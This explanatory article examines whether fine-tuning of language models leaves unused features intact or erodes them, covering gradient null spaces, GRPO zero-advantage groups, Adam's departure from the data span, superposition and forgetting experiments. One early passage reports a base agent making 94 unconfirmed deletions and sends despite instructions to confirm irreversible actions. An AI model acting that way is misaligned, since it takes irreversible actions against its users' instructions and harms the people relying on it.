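# Passive neglect and active pruning of reward-irrelevant features under gradient descent

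## What it means for training to neglect or to prune a feature

Passive neglect and active pruning are two accounts of what happens to information in a neural network when further training makes no use of it. A network trained on a large body of text can detect many patterns, most of which are irrelevant to any one later task. According to the neglect account, training on that task leaves the network's ability to detect the other patterns unchanged because nothing in the procedure acts on it, while according to the pruning account, some part of the procedure weakens that ability because it goes unused. The question comes up mainly for large language models, which developers first train on general text (pretraining) and then train further towards narrower goals (fine-tuning).

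In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, for example, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two pretrained models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, on about 47,000 mathematics problems and nothing else. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a program scored each solution only on whether its final answer matched the correct one. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then made solutions more likely if they scored above their group's average. The researchers also switched off the usual penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original.

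A model of this kind has also learned a good deal about the consequences of actions. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, sort an office assistant's tools into four classes by what a call does to the world: pure computation, reading, writing and destructive action. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients have read it and that can't be undone. Such knowledge doesn't help with algebra, so after training on 47,000 mathematics problems the model may no longer represent the fact that some actions have side effects and that some of those are permanent. General-knowledge scores suggest that a lot survives (Qwen2.5-7B went from 86.9 to 90.7 on the science test SciQ). However, *GCPO* (2026) reports that another model, GLM4-9B, lost 14.97 points on tool use after GRPO on mathematics. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning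 Gains*, also warn that prolonged training on automatically checked rewards can make models forget basic skills unless something preserves them.

The answer matters in practice because an agent can be led to use such knowledge only if it has kept it. A small intervention may be enough. The original Qwen2.5-7B already had knowledge it was not using before any mathematics training. When Shi and colleagues set 16 of its internal features to a fixed high value, it correctly answered about 56% of a set of SciQ questions that it had previously got wrong. They had picked questions that the trained model could answer, so the figure does not measure performance on SciQ as a whole.

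Behaviour alone often cannot show whether a model represents a feature. Kovalenko and Redchych counted 94 unconfirmed deletions and sends by their base model on one test set, although its instructions told it to confirm anything irreversible. The count is equally consistent with a model that does not represent irreversibility and one that represents it but does not act on it. Training on examples taught the model to ask first, but where it had never seen the tools' effects spelled out, it learned to associate asking with particular tool names, and the habit largely failed to carry over to new tools. A feature's persistence can also be unwelcome, since a developer who has trained a model out of some dangerous behaviour would rather the knowledge behind it were gone.

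### Gradient descent, features and readouts

A neural network computes its output by passing numbers through a series of layers, and its weights are the adjustable numbers that determine what each layer does. Training needs a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are bad; in reinforcement learning, lowering the loss amounts to raising the expected reward. Gradient descent works out, for every weight w, how much the loss L would change if that weight changed slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

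w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size. If changing a weight slightly would not affect the loss on the training inputs, the derivative is zero and the weight stays the same.

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has neurons. A feature is a pattern in the input that a layer encodes in those activations. It is not always clear what counts as a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the origin of much of the current vocabulary: any function of the input, any property a human would recognise, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They lean towards the last but admit that it is slightly circular.

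What makes features tractable is the hypothesis that a layer encodes each one as a direction. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, write the activation of a layer in response to input x as

a(x) = Σ_i f_i(x) φ_i

The number f_i(x) measures how strongly feature i is present in the input, and the feature vector φ_i gives the direction and length with which the layer encodes that feature. For example, a picture of a lemon makes f_yellow large, so the layer adds a large multiple of φ_yellow to the rest of its representation. The hypothesis has exceptions (days of the week seem to need more than one dimension), but it holds widely enough to be the standard starting point.

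Encoding a feature is useful only if later weights extract it. We model this step as a readout vector r_i, which later layers multiply with the activation. The result should approximate the feature's value: r_i·a(x) ≈ f_i(x). Expanding the product shows how this approximation can fail.

r_i·a(x) = (r_i·φ_i) f_i(x) + Σ_{j≠i} (r_i·φ_j) f_j(x)

The leading term is the signal, and the sum is cross-talk from every other feature whose vector is not at right angles to the readout. If the unit vectors for "yellow" and "round" have a cosine of 0.5, and the readout for "yellow" points along φ_yellow, then a round blue object registers as half yellow.

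### Superposition and allocated capacity

Giving each feature its own dimension would prevent cross-talk, but language models appear to encode far more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 90% of inputs, the networks represented all five, arranged in a pentagon.

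Features can share a dimension with few errors if they are rarely active. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) describes the smallest case, in which two features lie on a single line, one pointing left and the other right. A readout that treats positive values as one feature and negative values as the other makes a mistake only when both are active and cancel out. If each is independently active on one input in a hundred, both are active on only one in ten thousand.

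How much of a dimension a feature has to itself is its allocated capacity. The formula, in the notation used so far, is that of Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*:

C_i = (φ_i·φ_i)² / Σ_j (φ_i·φ_j)²

The numerator depends on the length of the feature's own vector. The denominator adds up that vector's squared overlaps with all feature vectors in the layer, including itself, so C_i lies between 0 and 1 (C_i is set to 0 by convention if the vector has length zero). The capacities in a layer add up to at most the number of dimensions.

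If two features have vectors of length 1 with a cosine of c between them, each vector's dot product with itself is 1 and with the other is c, so C = 1/(1 + c²) for both. At c = 0, C is 1 and each feature has a full dimension. At c = 0.5, C is 0.8. At c = 1, the vectors coincide and C is 0.5, so the two features share one dimension and cannot be told apart linearly.

A vector's length also affects capacity, but only when the vectors overlap. If c stays at 0.5 and the first vector shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls from 0.8 to 0.5, while its neighbour's rises to about 0.94. If c = 0, the same shrinkage leaves both capacities at 1, even though a later layer tuned to the old length would receive a signal half as strong. Capacity describes geometry and, as the superposition survey points out, does not measure whether anything downstream uses the feature.

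### Silent features and active but uninformative ones

A feature is irrelevant to the reward if its value does not help to predict or obtain the reward in training. This covers two different situations, and the dispute over whether training neglects or prunes a given feature is largely about which situation the feature is in.

A silent feature is inactive, with f_i(x) = 0, on every training input x. For example, a feature representing "this message will reach other people" is presumably inactive on a quadratic equation. An active but uninformative feature responds during training but does not help. For example, a feature representing "this text is in English" is active on every word of an English problem set but does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

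Masip and colleagues distinguish silent features from active but uninformative ones using two averages over the training inputs. The first is the average of f_i(x)², which shows whether the feature is active at all. The second, which they call the feature's contribution, is the average of y(x)f_i(x), where y is the target that the model should predict. Both are zero for a silent feature. For an active but uninformative feature, the first is positive and the second is close to zero. The distinction matters because a silent feature contributes nothing to the gradient, whereas an active but uninformative one affects the output and so can receive updates even though it is of no use.

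Features that represent side effects do not fit neatly under either neglect or pruning. A word problem might say that Ann has twelve files and permanently deletes three of them. The answer is nine whether or not the deleted files can be recovered, but the wording may well activate a feature for irreversible loss. The same feature could be inactive on thousands of problems and active but uninformative on a few dozen. In reinforcement learning, the inputs also include the text that the model writes on its way to an answer, so the problem set alone does not determine which features stay inactive.

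### Three things that can happen to an unused feature

Training may leave the feature's vector and readout unchanged, which is passive neglect in the strict sense.

Training may also damage the feature by accident, which is called interference. Features share weights, so an update that improves the model's algebra can turn or shorten the vector of an unrelated feature that depends on the same weights. The damage depends on how much the feature overlaps with whatever training is changing, so a feature that is valuable for some other task would be damaged as badly as a useless one with the same overlap.

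Training may instead remove the feature systematically, which is active pruning. In this case, the feature is vulnerable because it is unused. The most obvious candidate cause is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, while the gradient can rebuild only what the task needs. Limited capacity is another possible cause. In the toy model of Scherlis and colleagues, the best allocation gives the least important features no capacity, but this result describes an ideal end state and does not show that a short fine-tuning run would reach it.

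We cannot tell from a single weakened feature whether interference or pruning is the cause. We would have to compare many features to see whether those that overlap more with the new task weaken more, or whether unused features weaken more than used ones with the same overlap. With longer training, pruning should continue for as long as a feature stays unused, while interference through shared weights should ease off once the new task stops changing those weights.

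### A feature that is gone and a feature that is no longer read

A network can lose a feature in two ways. In the first, the layer no longer encodes the feature because its vector has shrunk to zero or merged with others. In the second, called readout misalignment, the layer still encodes the feature but later weights no longer extract it correctly. Masip and colleagues stress that later layers cannot compensate for a loss of capacity, but if a feature has kept its full capacity, realigning the readouts restores performance.

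Neglect and pruning look the same from the outside, which recent experiments show can be misleading. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained small language models on an artificial grammar in which every symbol has several interchangeable expansions. They then fine-tuned the models to imitate text from which half of those expansions were missing. The missing forms soon fell from about half of all expansions in the models' output to almost none. Yet the models still represented a missing form almost exactly as they represented its surviving synonyms, and could still interpret it when it appeared in a prompt. They lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more training. This is a fairly demanding test of persistence, because the fine-tuning directly discouraged the models from producing the missing forms, whereas a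 reward indifferent to those forms would not.

Studies of factual knowledge also suggest that a model can stop producing what it learned without losing all of it. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes models trained on invented biographies. During fine-tuning, their performance on one group of facts collapsed, then recovered without the models seeing those facts again, and later eroded. The recovery must have come from knowledge that survived the collapse. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model learned facts from repeated statements and later could not produce them in answer to any test question, but the facts still kept about 69% of the log-probability they had gained when the model learned them.

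It therefore helps to ask separately whether a feature is represented, whether a given kind of readout can recover it, and whether the model uses it. The superposition survey uses these distinctions to grade evidence, and claims that a model uses a feature only when an experiment shows that changing the feature changes behaviour. The survey also shows why a poor score from a linear probe doesn't prove that a feature is gone, since it may only mean that the probe was too simple. In the example of two features on one line, the best linear readout recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, while a simple nonlinear readout recovers nearly all of it.

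### The argument for passive neglect

Gradient descent changes a weight only to the extent that the change would affect the loss on the training inputs. If a feature is inactive on all of them, its vector is multiplied by zero in every example, so its update is exactly zero. The reward also doesn't penalize the model for holding information that the reward doesn't depend on, so the model gains nothing by clearing that information out. Features that are active but uninformative are under little more pressure. They disturb the output only where a readout picks them up, and a small rotation of that readout removes both the disturbance and the pressure on the feature. A model with billions of weights has plenty of room to make such corrections without changing much else. Reinforcement learning strengthens the case for neglect, since a reward for final answers does not prescribe how the model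 should reach them. Shi and colleagues interpret it as reinforcing the computations that already lead to correct answers and leaving much of the remaining structure intact. A model fine-tuned only on algebra should then represent the fact that a sent email is permanent as well as it did at the end of pretraining.

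## When no gradient reaches a feature

Linear regression is the simplest setting in which one can prove passive neglect. The model has a weight vector w and predicts w·x for an input x. Training lowers the squared error on n examples:

L(w) = ½ Σ_k (w·x_k − y_k)²

The gradient of this loss is

∇L(w) = Σ_k (w·x_k − y_k) x_k

Each term of the gradient is a training input multiplied by a scalar error, so the gradient is a linear combination of the training inputs, whatever the current weights are. If a direction u is orthogonal to every training input, so that u·x_k = 0 for all k, then u·∇L(w) = 0 at every step and u·w stays constant throughout training. These directions form the null space of the data, which has dimension at least d − n for d weights and n examples.

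Suppose a model has two weights, starting at w = (0.5, 0.8), and its only training example is x = (1, 0) with target 2. Each coordinate of x is the value of a feature, so the second feature is always zero in training. The gradient is (w₁ − 2, 0). With a step size of 0.5, w₁ goes from 0.5 to 1.25 to 1.625 and on towards 2. Meanwhile, w₂ stays at 0.8, whether that value is a good estimate left over from earlier training or a poor one.

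The proof holds for any loss that depends on w only through the predictions, not just squared error, because the gradient has the same form. It also covers training on random batches, since a batch's gradient is a combination of the inputs in that batch, and momentum, which adds a running average of these gradients to each step. Gradient descent therefore ends at the solution closest to the starting point among those that fit the data. Ghane, Akhtiamov and Hassibi (2026) use this known result as their baseline in *Dual Space Preconditioning for Gradient Descent in the Overparameterized Regime*. When training starts from zero, this is the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, as *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) notes. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, so in the linear case it keeps everything about them that the new data do not determine.

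### Where the chain rule gives zero

In a network with several layers, a gradient is a product of factors. Let a layer's activation be a(x) = Σ_i f_i(x) φ_i, and treat the feature vectors φ_i as adjustable, as Masip and colleagues do. If a later layer computes s = r·a(x) with a readout r, one input contributes

∂L/∂φ_i = f_i(x) · (∂L/∂s) · r

The product is zero if the feature is inactive (a silent feature is inactive on every training input), if no error signal arrives from the output, or if the readout is zero. Weight decay still acts in all three cases because it does not depend on the data.

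No gradient passes through a closed gate. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, z), so when z is negative the output is constant at zero and the weights that produced z get no gradient through that unit. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and the experts it does not select get no gradient for that token. A feature behind a gate is fully protected from gradient updates only if the gate stays closed on all training inputs throughout training. A closed gate can open later, because training also changes the weights that feed it. Many current language models also use smooth activation functions, which have no flat region, so the gradient through a nearly closed unit is small but not zero.

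A zero readout blocks the gradient to even an active feature, but only briefly, because the readout has its own gradient. In the model of Masip and colleagues, the first step from a zero readout adds η·β_i·φ_i to the readout for each feature, where β_i is the feature's contribution. A feature unrelated to the target adds nothing in theory, but its contribution is rarely exactly zero in a finite dataset. A nonzero readout r orthogonal to φ_i gives weaker protection. The output does not currently depend on the feature, but the gradient on φ_i still points along r whenever the feature is active and there is an error.

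The error signal can also vanish because the model already matches the training data. Luo and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which fine-tuning adjusts a linear readout on fixed features. The first step is proportional to p_ft(y|x) − p_pre(y|x), the difference between the next-token probabilities in the fine-tuning data and those in the pretraining data. If a context's continuations are equally frequent in both datasets, the expected update from that context is zero, whatever features it activates. Updates from individual batches still vary around this average.

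### When every sampled answer earns the same reward

Reinforcement learning has its own route to a zero gradient. GRPO, the algorithm in the mathematics experiment of Shi and colleagues, gives answer i in a group of G the advantage

Â_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

The update then makes each answer more or less likely in proportion to its advantage. If all answers earn the same reward, every numerator and the standard deviation are zero, and implementations set the advantages to zero by convention. A lemma in *ExTra* (2026) states that, under this convention, the reward part of the objective has zero gradient for every setting of the weights, so no weight receives a reward-driven update from that prompt.

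For rewards of 0 or 1, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the size of the step exactly. If k of the G answers are correct, the step is

√(k(G − k))/G × (average score of correct answers − average score of incorrect answers)

where an answer's score is the gradient of its log-probability. With eight answers, the first factor is 0.5 when four are correct, about 0.33 when one or seven are, and 0 when none or all are. A problem that the model nearly always solves can therefore still produce a sizeable update on the occasion when one answer fails.

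In the earlier word problem, Ann permanently deletes three of her twelve files. If all the sampled answers are correct, the problem produces no reward-driven update, so reward on this problem does not change a feature for irreversible loss, just as if the wording had never activated it. How long this lasts depends on how often the answers agree. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) tracked 156 prompts through five GRPO runs with eight answers per group. Every prompt produced an update at least once, hard prompts on an average of 2.14 steps per run and easy ones on 5.26. When one prompt produces no update, other prompts in the same batch still change the weights that all prompts share.

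A KL penalty, if the developer uses one, still acts on a group whose answers all earn the same reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had either always or never solved in 512 attempts. On these problems the KL term, which pulls the model's outputs back towards those of the original model, dominated the update. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes two variants of GRPO that avoid the zero advantages in such groups. DAPO resamples the groups, and RL-ZVP constructs non-zero advantages for them from the model's uncertainty about each token.

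### A feature that stays while its readout moves

An unchanged feature can still become less useful. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues established this theoretically in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), which concerns fine-tuning with a new output layer, mainly for image classifiers. They analyse a two-layer linear network that computes v·(Bx), where the matrix B extracts features and the vector v weights them to produce the output. The gradient on B again has the training inputs as a factor. They prove that for any input x orthogonal to all the fine-tuning inputs, the representation Bx keeps its initial value throughout training. The output v·(Bx) can still change because v does.

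A small example shows the damage this can do. A network computes a single internal number, b·x, and outputs that number times a readout weight v. The pretrained b is (1, 1) and the correct function is 2x₁ + 2x₂, so b is already right and v should be 2. The readout weight starts at zero, and all fine-tuning examples lie on the first axis. If we train only v, it rises to 2 and the network is correct everywhere.

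If we train v and b together, b₂ stays at 1, as the lemma requires, but b₁ and v both change. Very small gradient steps keep v² − b₁² constant, here at −1, and fitting the data requires v·b₁ = 2. The solution is b₁ ≈ 1.60 and v ≈ 1.25, so the network computes about 2x₁ + 1.25x₂. It makes no error on the training axis but gives 1.25 instead of 2 for the input (0, 1), even though b₂, which handles this input, never changed. This is readout misalignment caused by neglect, because training adjusted the readout to suit the features it had altered but not the one that received no gradient.

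Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound on this kind of error that holds throughout training, so stopping early does not avoid the error. The bound grows with the distance between the initial readout and the correct one. They therefore recommend fitting the readout with the features frozen before training the whole network. The table gives average accuracies from their experiments with real networks, both on new examples like the training data and on test sets from a different distribution (for instance, photographs after training on sketches).

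| Method | Similar examples | Different distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Train all weights | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Train only the readout | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Readout first, then all weights | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Reinforcement learning on a language model usually keeps the pretrained output layer instead of attaching a new one. That layer already works well for much of what the model does, so this source of damage should be smaller, though the theorem doesn't cover that case.

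The same experiments show how far a real network departs from the lemma. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 image classifier to recognise 17 kinds of animal and measured how far the representation of each image moved. The average distance was 0.0188 for images like those in training and 0.0167 for images of different subtypes, such as polar bears when the training set had black bears and sloth bears. Representations of the unfamiliar subtypes moved less, as predicted, but still 89% as far as those of the familiar ones. A polar bear shares most of its visual features with a black bear, so its representation is far from perpendicular to the training data.

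### Features that survive because they move slowly

Newer theory, from September 2026, covers a nonlinear network. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study a network that computes

f(x) = Σ_i a_i max(0, w_i·x)

Pretraining has given m of the hidden units the right weight vectors. One more unit has a tiny weight vector pointing in a random direction, and the new task requires the m old features and one new one. In two-timescale fine-tuning, the output weights a_i learn much faster than the hidden vectors w_i. In the limit, the output weights are always optimal for the current hidden units.

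Under these conditions each hidden vector keeps its length and can only turn, at a rate proportional to 1/‖w_i‖². If an old vector has length 1 and the new one has length 0.01, the new one turns 10,000 times as fast for the same gradient on the unit's direction. In the limit as the new vector's initial length goes to zero, the old vectors stay fixed while the new one turns to align with its target. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the input dimension d and does not depend on m, provided that d is at least of order m².

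The inputs are random Gaussian vectors, so each old unit is active on about half of them and its gradient is generally not zero. The old features survive because their units move slowly relative to the new one. The theorem proves this for the initial phase, when the new feature forms. The new task also uses every old feature, so the result shows how fine-tuning can add a feature without spoiling useful ones, but gives no direct evidence about features that are irrelevant to the task.

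Boursier and Flammarion also ran an experiment with 20 old features, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 examples. To measure damage to the hidden units alone, they refitted the output weights before testing the network on its pretraining task. Two-timescale training caused almost no damage. Training both layers at the same rate damaged the old features considerably, and so did the remedy that Kumar and colleagues recommend. That remedy fits the output weights before the new feature exists, so they compensate for its absence. They then have to change again once the feature appears, and the old hidden units change with them. The remedy therefore works best when the pretrained features already suffice for the new task.

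### Why Adam breaks the guarantee

Developers usually train language models with Adam or a close variant rather than plain gradient descent. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size, so weights with large gradients and weights with small ones move by similar amounts. On the first step, each weight's update is close to the step size times the sign of its gradient.

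This turns the update away from the data. Suppose every training input lies along (2, 1). The gradient also lies along (2, 1), and plain gradient descent never changes the component of the weights along the orthogonal unit vector (1, −2)/√5. A sign-like step goes along (1, 1) instead. Its component along the orthogonal vector is

(1·1 + 1·(−2))/√5 = −1/√5 ≈ −0.45

The step has length √2 ≈ 1.41, so about a third of its length lies along a direction where the data provide no gradient.

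The error does not cancel out by the end of training. Suppose the only training input is (2, 1), with target 3, and both weights start at zero. Gradient descent ends at (1.2, 0.6), and small sign steps end at (1, 1). Both predict 3 on the training input. On the input (1, −2), which is at right angles to the training input, the gradient descent solution predicts 0, as the model did before training, but the sign-step solution predicts −1.

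Shah, Basu and colleagues (2020), in *On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression*, analysed this effect for methods that rescale gradients. Methods that rescale each weight's gradient separately can give the weights a component outside the span of the data, which grows for a while and then levels off. Ghane and colleagues call update rules that avoid this span-preserving. Two examples are dividing the whole gradient by its length and clipping it when its length exceeds a threshold, since both rescale the gradient without changing its direction. An Adam-like rule without momentum is not span-preserving. In a test with two weights and data along (1, 2), its final weights depended on the step size, although the loss reached zero each time.

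Ghane and colleagues also show that, under their assumptions, the distance between the end points of the Adam-like rule and gradient descent is at most a constant times the distance gradient descent travels from its start. The two methods may therefore give similar results when fine-tuning starts close to a solution, although the constant can be large.

Adam still leaves a weight unchanged if its gradient has been zero since training began, because the running average is then zero too, and rescaling zero gives zero. In the earlier example with data on the first axis, Adam would also leave w₂ at 0.8, and it would not change the internal weights of an expert that the router never selects. But a weight can move on a step where its gradient is zero if earlier gradients were not, because the running average carries over. If the rewards within each group of a GRPO batch are identical, Adam can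 still move the weights because of previous batches.

This distinction matters under superposition because most feature vectors run obliquely across many neurons, so a silent feature shares neurons with active ones. The gradient of the matrix W that reads the layer is a sum of error vectors times training activations. Plain gradient descent therefore changes each row of W only by a combination of those activations, as in linear regression. If φ_i is orthogonal to all the training activations, these updates leave Wφ_i unchanged. Adam rescales each entry of the gradient separately, which generally changes Wφ_i even though the feature was never active.

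### What exact neglect requires

Training leaves a feature exactly as it was only if the update is zero in every weight direction the feature depends on, both in the layers that compute it and in those that read it. A feature that is inactive in just one layer can therefore still change. For each weight matrix involved, the training activations entering it must have no component along the activations the feature needs, unless another factor in the gradient is zero.

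For training to leave a feature unchanged, no gradient can reach it at any step. Kumar and colleagues could prove their lemma because their feature extractor acts directly on inputs that never change. In a deep network, the inputs to a middle layer are the activations of earlier layers, which training also changes, so a feature that starts at right angles to the training activations may overlap with them later. In reinforcement learning, the model's own answers also change and may activate features that were inactive at first.

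The optimiser must also keep its updates within the span of the data, or the individual weights must have zero gradients throughout training. No data-independent term, such as weight decay, may act on the weights.

In the linear case, one step of plain gradient descent changes the prediction for an input u by −η Σ_k (w·x_k − y_k)(x_k·u). If the data are nearly at right angles to u, the overlaps x_k·u are small and the change is proportionately small. Under Adam, the change is not proportional to the overlap. In the example with data along (2, 1), the prediction changed even though the overlap was exactly zero.

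## When a feature is active but does not help

An active but uninformative feature that affects the output adds error, and gradient descent reduces error. Suppose a model predicts a target y with s + c·x, where s is a useful signal, x is an irrelevant input and c is the weight on it. If x is independent of s and y, with mean zero and variance σ², the average squared loss is

½E[(s + c·x − y)²] = ½E[(s − y)²] + ½c²σ²

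The irrelevant input adds ½c²σ² however good the rest of the model is. The gradient on c is σ²c, so each step multiplies c by 1 − ησ². With η = 0.1 and σ² = 1, half of the influence is gone after about seven steps. (If x had a nonzero mean, the model could use it as a constant offset, and part of c might survive.)

So training removes the influence of x on the output. A network with several layers may still encode the feature, because it can remove the influence by changing the readout, the encoding, or both.

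### How the removal divides between encoding and readout

The smallest network with both parts outputs a·b·x, where a is the strength with which the first layer encodes x and b is the readout weight. Since x is irrelevant, the best output is zero and the loss is ½σ²a²b². Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the two weights change as follows:

da/dt = −σ²ab²

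db/dt = −σ²a²b

Both a² and b² therefore fall at the rate 2σ²a²b², so a² − b² stays constant. The loss keeps falling until one weight reaches zero. If a starts larger, b goes to zero and a ends at √(a₀² − b₀²). The table compares this with sign descent, the simplified form of Adam used in the earlier examples.

| Initial encoding a₀ | Initial readout b₀ | Final a, gradient flow | Final a, sign descent |
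|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a feature's readout is weak compared with its encoding, training removes the readout and leaves most of the encoding. If the readout is at least as strong as the encoding, the feature disappears from the first layer, though this can take a long time. When both weights start at 1 and σ² = 1, the encoding weight a equals 1/√(1 + 2t), so it halves by t = 1.5 but takes until about t = 50 to fall to a tenth. A short fine-tuning run might stop well before then.

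The constant a² − b² is a special case of a law proved in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018). For each neuron in a fully connected network, gradient flow preserves the difference between the squared norm of the incoming weights and that of the outgoing weights. (*Keep the Momentum* (2024) credits the version for linear networks to earlier work by Arora and colleagues.) As a corollary, a network trained from very small initial weights keeps its layers at similar magnitudes. This does not imply that irrelevant features disappear, as they do when a and b are equal in magnitude. The law concerns a neuron's total weights, and a neuron usually serves many features, so we cannot infer from it how strongly the network uses any one of them.

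Real optimisers follow the law only approximately because finite steps break exact conservation (*Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, 2023). The effect is small here, since a step size of 0.1 changes the 0.87 in the table to 0.86. The choice of optimiser matters more. *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2026) shows that sign descent follows different balance equations. In this example it preserves |a| − |b| instead of a² − b², so the encoding falls to 0.5. Training with Adam may therefore push the removal further back into the network than the gradient-flow calculation suggests.

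The example also assumes that the readout serves no other purpose. If useful features depend on the same readout, the task keeps it in place, so the irrelevant feature's encoding has to change instead. Suppose an irrelevant feature has the vector (0.6, 0.8) and the task holds the readout at (1, 0). Training removes the first component and leaves (0, 0.8). The feature keeps 80% of its length but turns by about 37 degrees, and the readout no longer responds to it. How much of a feature is lost depends on how many of the layer's directions the task uses.

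### The feature-reader model

Masip and colleagues built their analysis of forgetting on a model of this kind. Their feature-reader model treats the feature values f_i(x) as given, encodes them with trainable vectors φ_i and produces its output with a trainable readout w:

ŷ(x) = w·Σ_i f_i(x)φ_i

Three averages over the new task's data determine what happens to each feature. One is the contribution β_i, the average of y·f_i. Another is the co-activation S_ij, the average of f_i·f_j, which is large when two features tend to be active together. The last is the average of the prediction error times f_i, which works out as

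e_i = Σ_j γ_j S_ij − β_i

where γ_j = w·φ_j is the strength with which the readout picks up feature j. For squared loss, Masip and colleagues derive the expected updates:

Δφ_i = −η e_i w

Δw = −η Σ_i e_i φ_i

Each feature vector moves only along the readout, and the readout moves along a weighted sum of the feature vectors. Retention is best when the new task leaves the old features inactive, so that e_i is zero for each of them. According to the theory, retention is worst for a feature that is active in both tasks but contributes with opposite signs, because training on the new task must then reverse the feature's influence.

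For an active but uninformative feature, β_i is about zero and e_i reduces to Σ_j γ_j S_ij. The term γ_i S_ii, from the two-weight example, shrinks the feature's influence on the output. The remaining terms come from other features that are active at the same time, and they can shift the irrelevant feature's representation while the model is still learning to use them. These shifts stop once the error no longer correlates with the feature. No term in the gradient then restores any length or separation the feature has lost, because the model performs the task equally well without it.

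Layers usually have more than one readout. With p readouts, the update to φ_i is a sum of p such terms, one along each readout. A feature vector at right angles to all of them has no influence on the output. If the layer has m dimensions and the readouts are linearly independent, these vectors form a null space with m − p dimensions. Suppose the task holds all the readouts fixed and training removes the part of an irrelevant feature's vector that lies in their span. In a layer with 20 dimensions, a randomly oriented vector would keep on average 95% of its squared length with one readout, 75% with five and nothing with twenty.

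A language model's output layer has one readout for every token in its vocabulary, usually far more than the preceding layer has dimensions, so every direction in that layer overlaps with at least one readout. Masip and colleagues also analyse a classifier that keeps its old classes as possible outputs while learning new ones. Every new example has a target of zero for the old classes, which pushes active features away from the old readouts. The strength of this push depends on the loss. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification and next-token prediction, the push from each old class is proportional to the probability that the model gives it. By the same reasoning, a token to which a language model already gives very low probability has almost no effect on the features.

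### Shared features, extra readouts and depth

To test the theory, Masip and colleagues trained the feature-reader model on five artificial regression tasks in a row. The model had 80 features, 20 dimensions and five readouts per task. Each feature was zero on 90% of inputs, and training used Adam for 10,000 epochs per task. In the Full condition, features from all tasks were active throughout, but only the current task's features contributed to its targets. In the None condition, each task activated its own separate set of features.

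Full produced much more forgetting. The old features became shorter and overlapped more, which reduced their allocated capacity (the degree to which a feature has its own direction). The old readouts also picked up more signal from irrelevant features. Adding readouts made all of these effects worse in Full, as expected from the shrinking null space.

Adding more linear layers to the encoder caused even more damage. Full almost wiped out the old features' capacity, and even None showed some forgetting. None's features kept most of their capacity, but their vectors grew longer, so the old readouts probably no longer matched their scale. Masip and colleagues conjecture that fading is the most likely damage in a deep network, because a change in any single layer can shorten a feature vector, whereas all layers must stay coordinated to preserve its direction.

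Another experiment varied how similarly two tasks used their shared features. The next table shows the results when the tasks shared all their features. Forgetting is the proportion of the original accuracy that the model lost.

| How the new task uses the old features | Forgetting |
|---|---|
| Opposite contributions | 33% |
| Contributions near zero | 36% |
| Identical contributions | 21% |

Uninformative features fared slightly worse than features the new task used in the opposite way, although opposite contributions are the worst case in the theory. A feature with an opposite contribution is still useful, and its vector grew in this experiment, while the gradient did not reinforce the uninformative features in this way.

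Fitting new readouts recovered much of the measured forgetting. When the tasks shared half their features and the contributions were again near zero, the original readouts lost 26% of their accuracy, but newly fitted ones lost only 12%. When the contributions were identical, newly fitted readouts lost almost nothing, because the features had only become stronger and the original readouts were calibrated to the features' former length. Accuracy with the original readouts therefore overstated the damage to the features, by a factor of about two when the contributions were near zero.

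### Fading in a vision transformer

Researchers specify the toy model's features in advance, but they have to find the features in a trained network. Masip and colleagues used a crosscoder, a tool that finds one shared list of features for several models and gives each feature a separate vector in each model. They applied it to a small vision transformer with six layers and 128 dimensions, trained on Split CIFAR-10, which divides ten image classes into five tasks of two classes each, such as dog and truck. The network learned the tasks one after another, with a new output layer for each.

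The five most important features of each task stayed active on later tasks, but their contributions changed considerably, a pattern that resembled the Full condition. Accuracy on old tasks dropped. Overlap in the last layer stayed roughly stable, while the feature vectors lengthened during their own task and shortened afterwards. Weight decay was zero, so it cannot explain the shortening.

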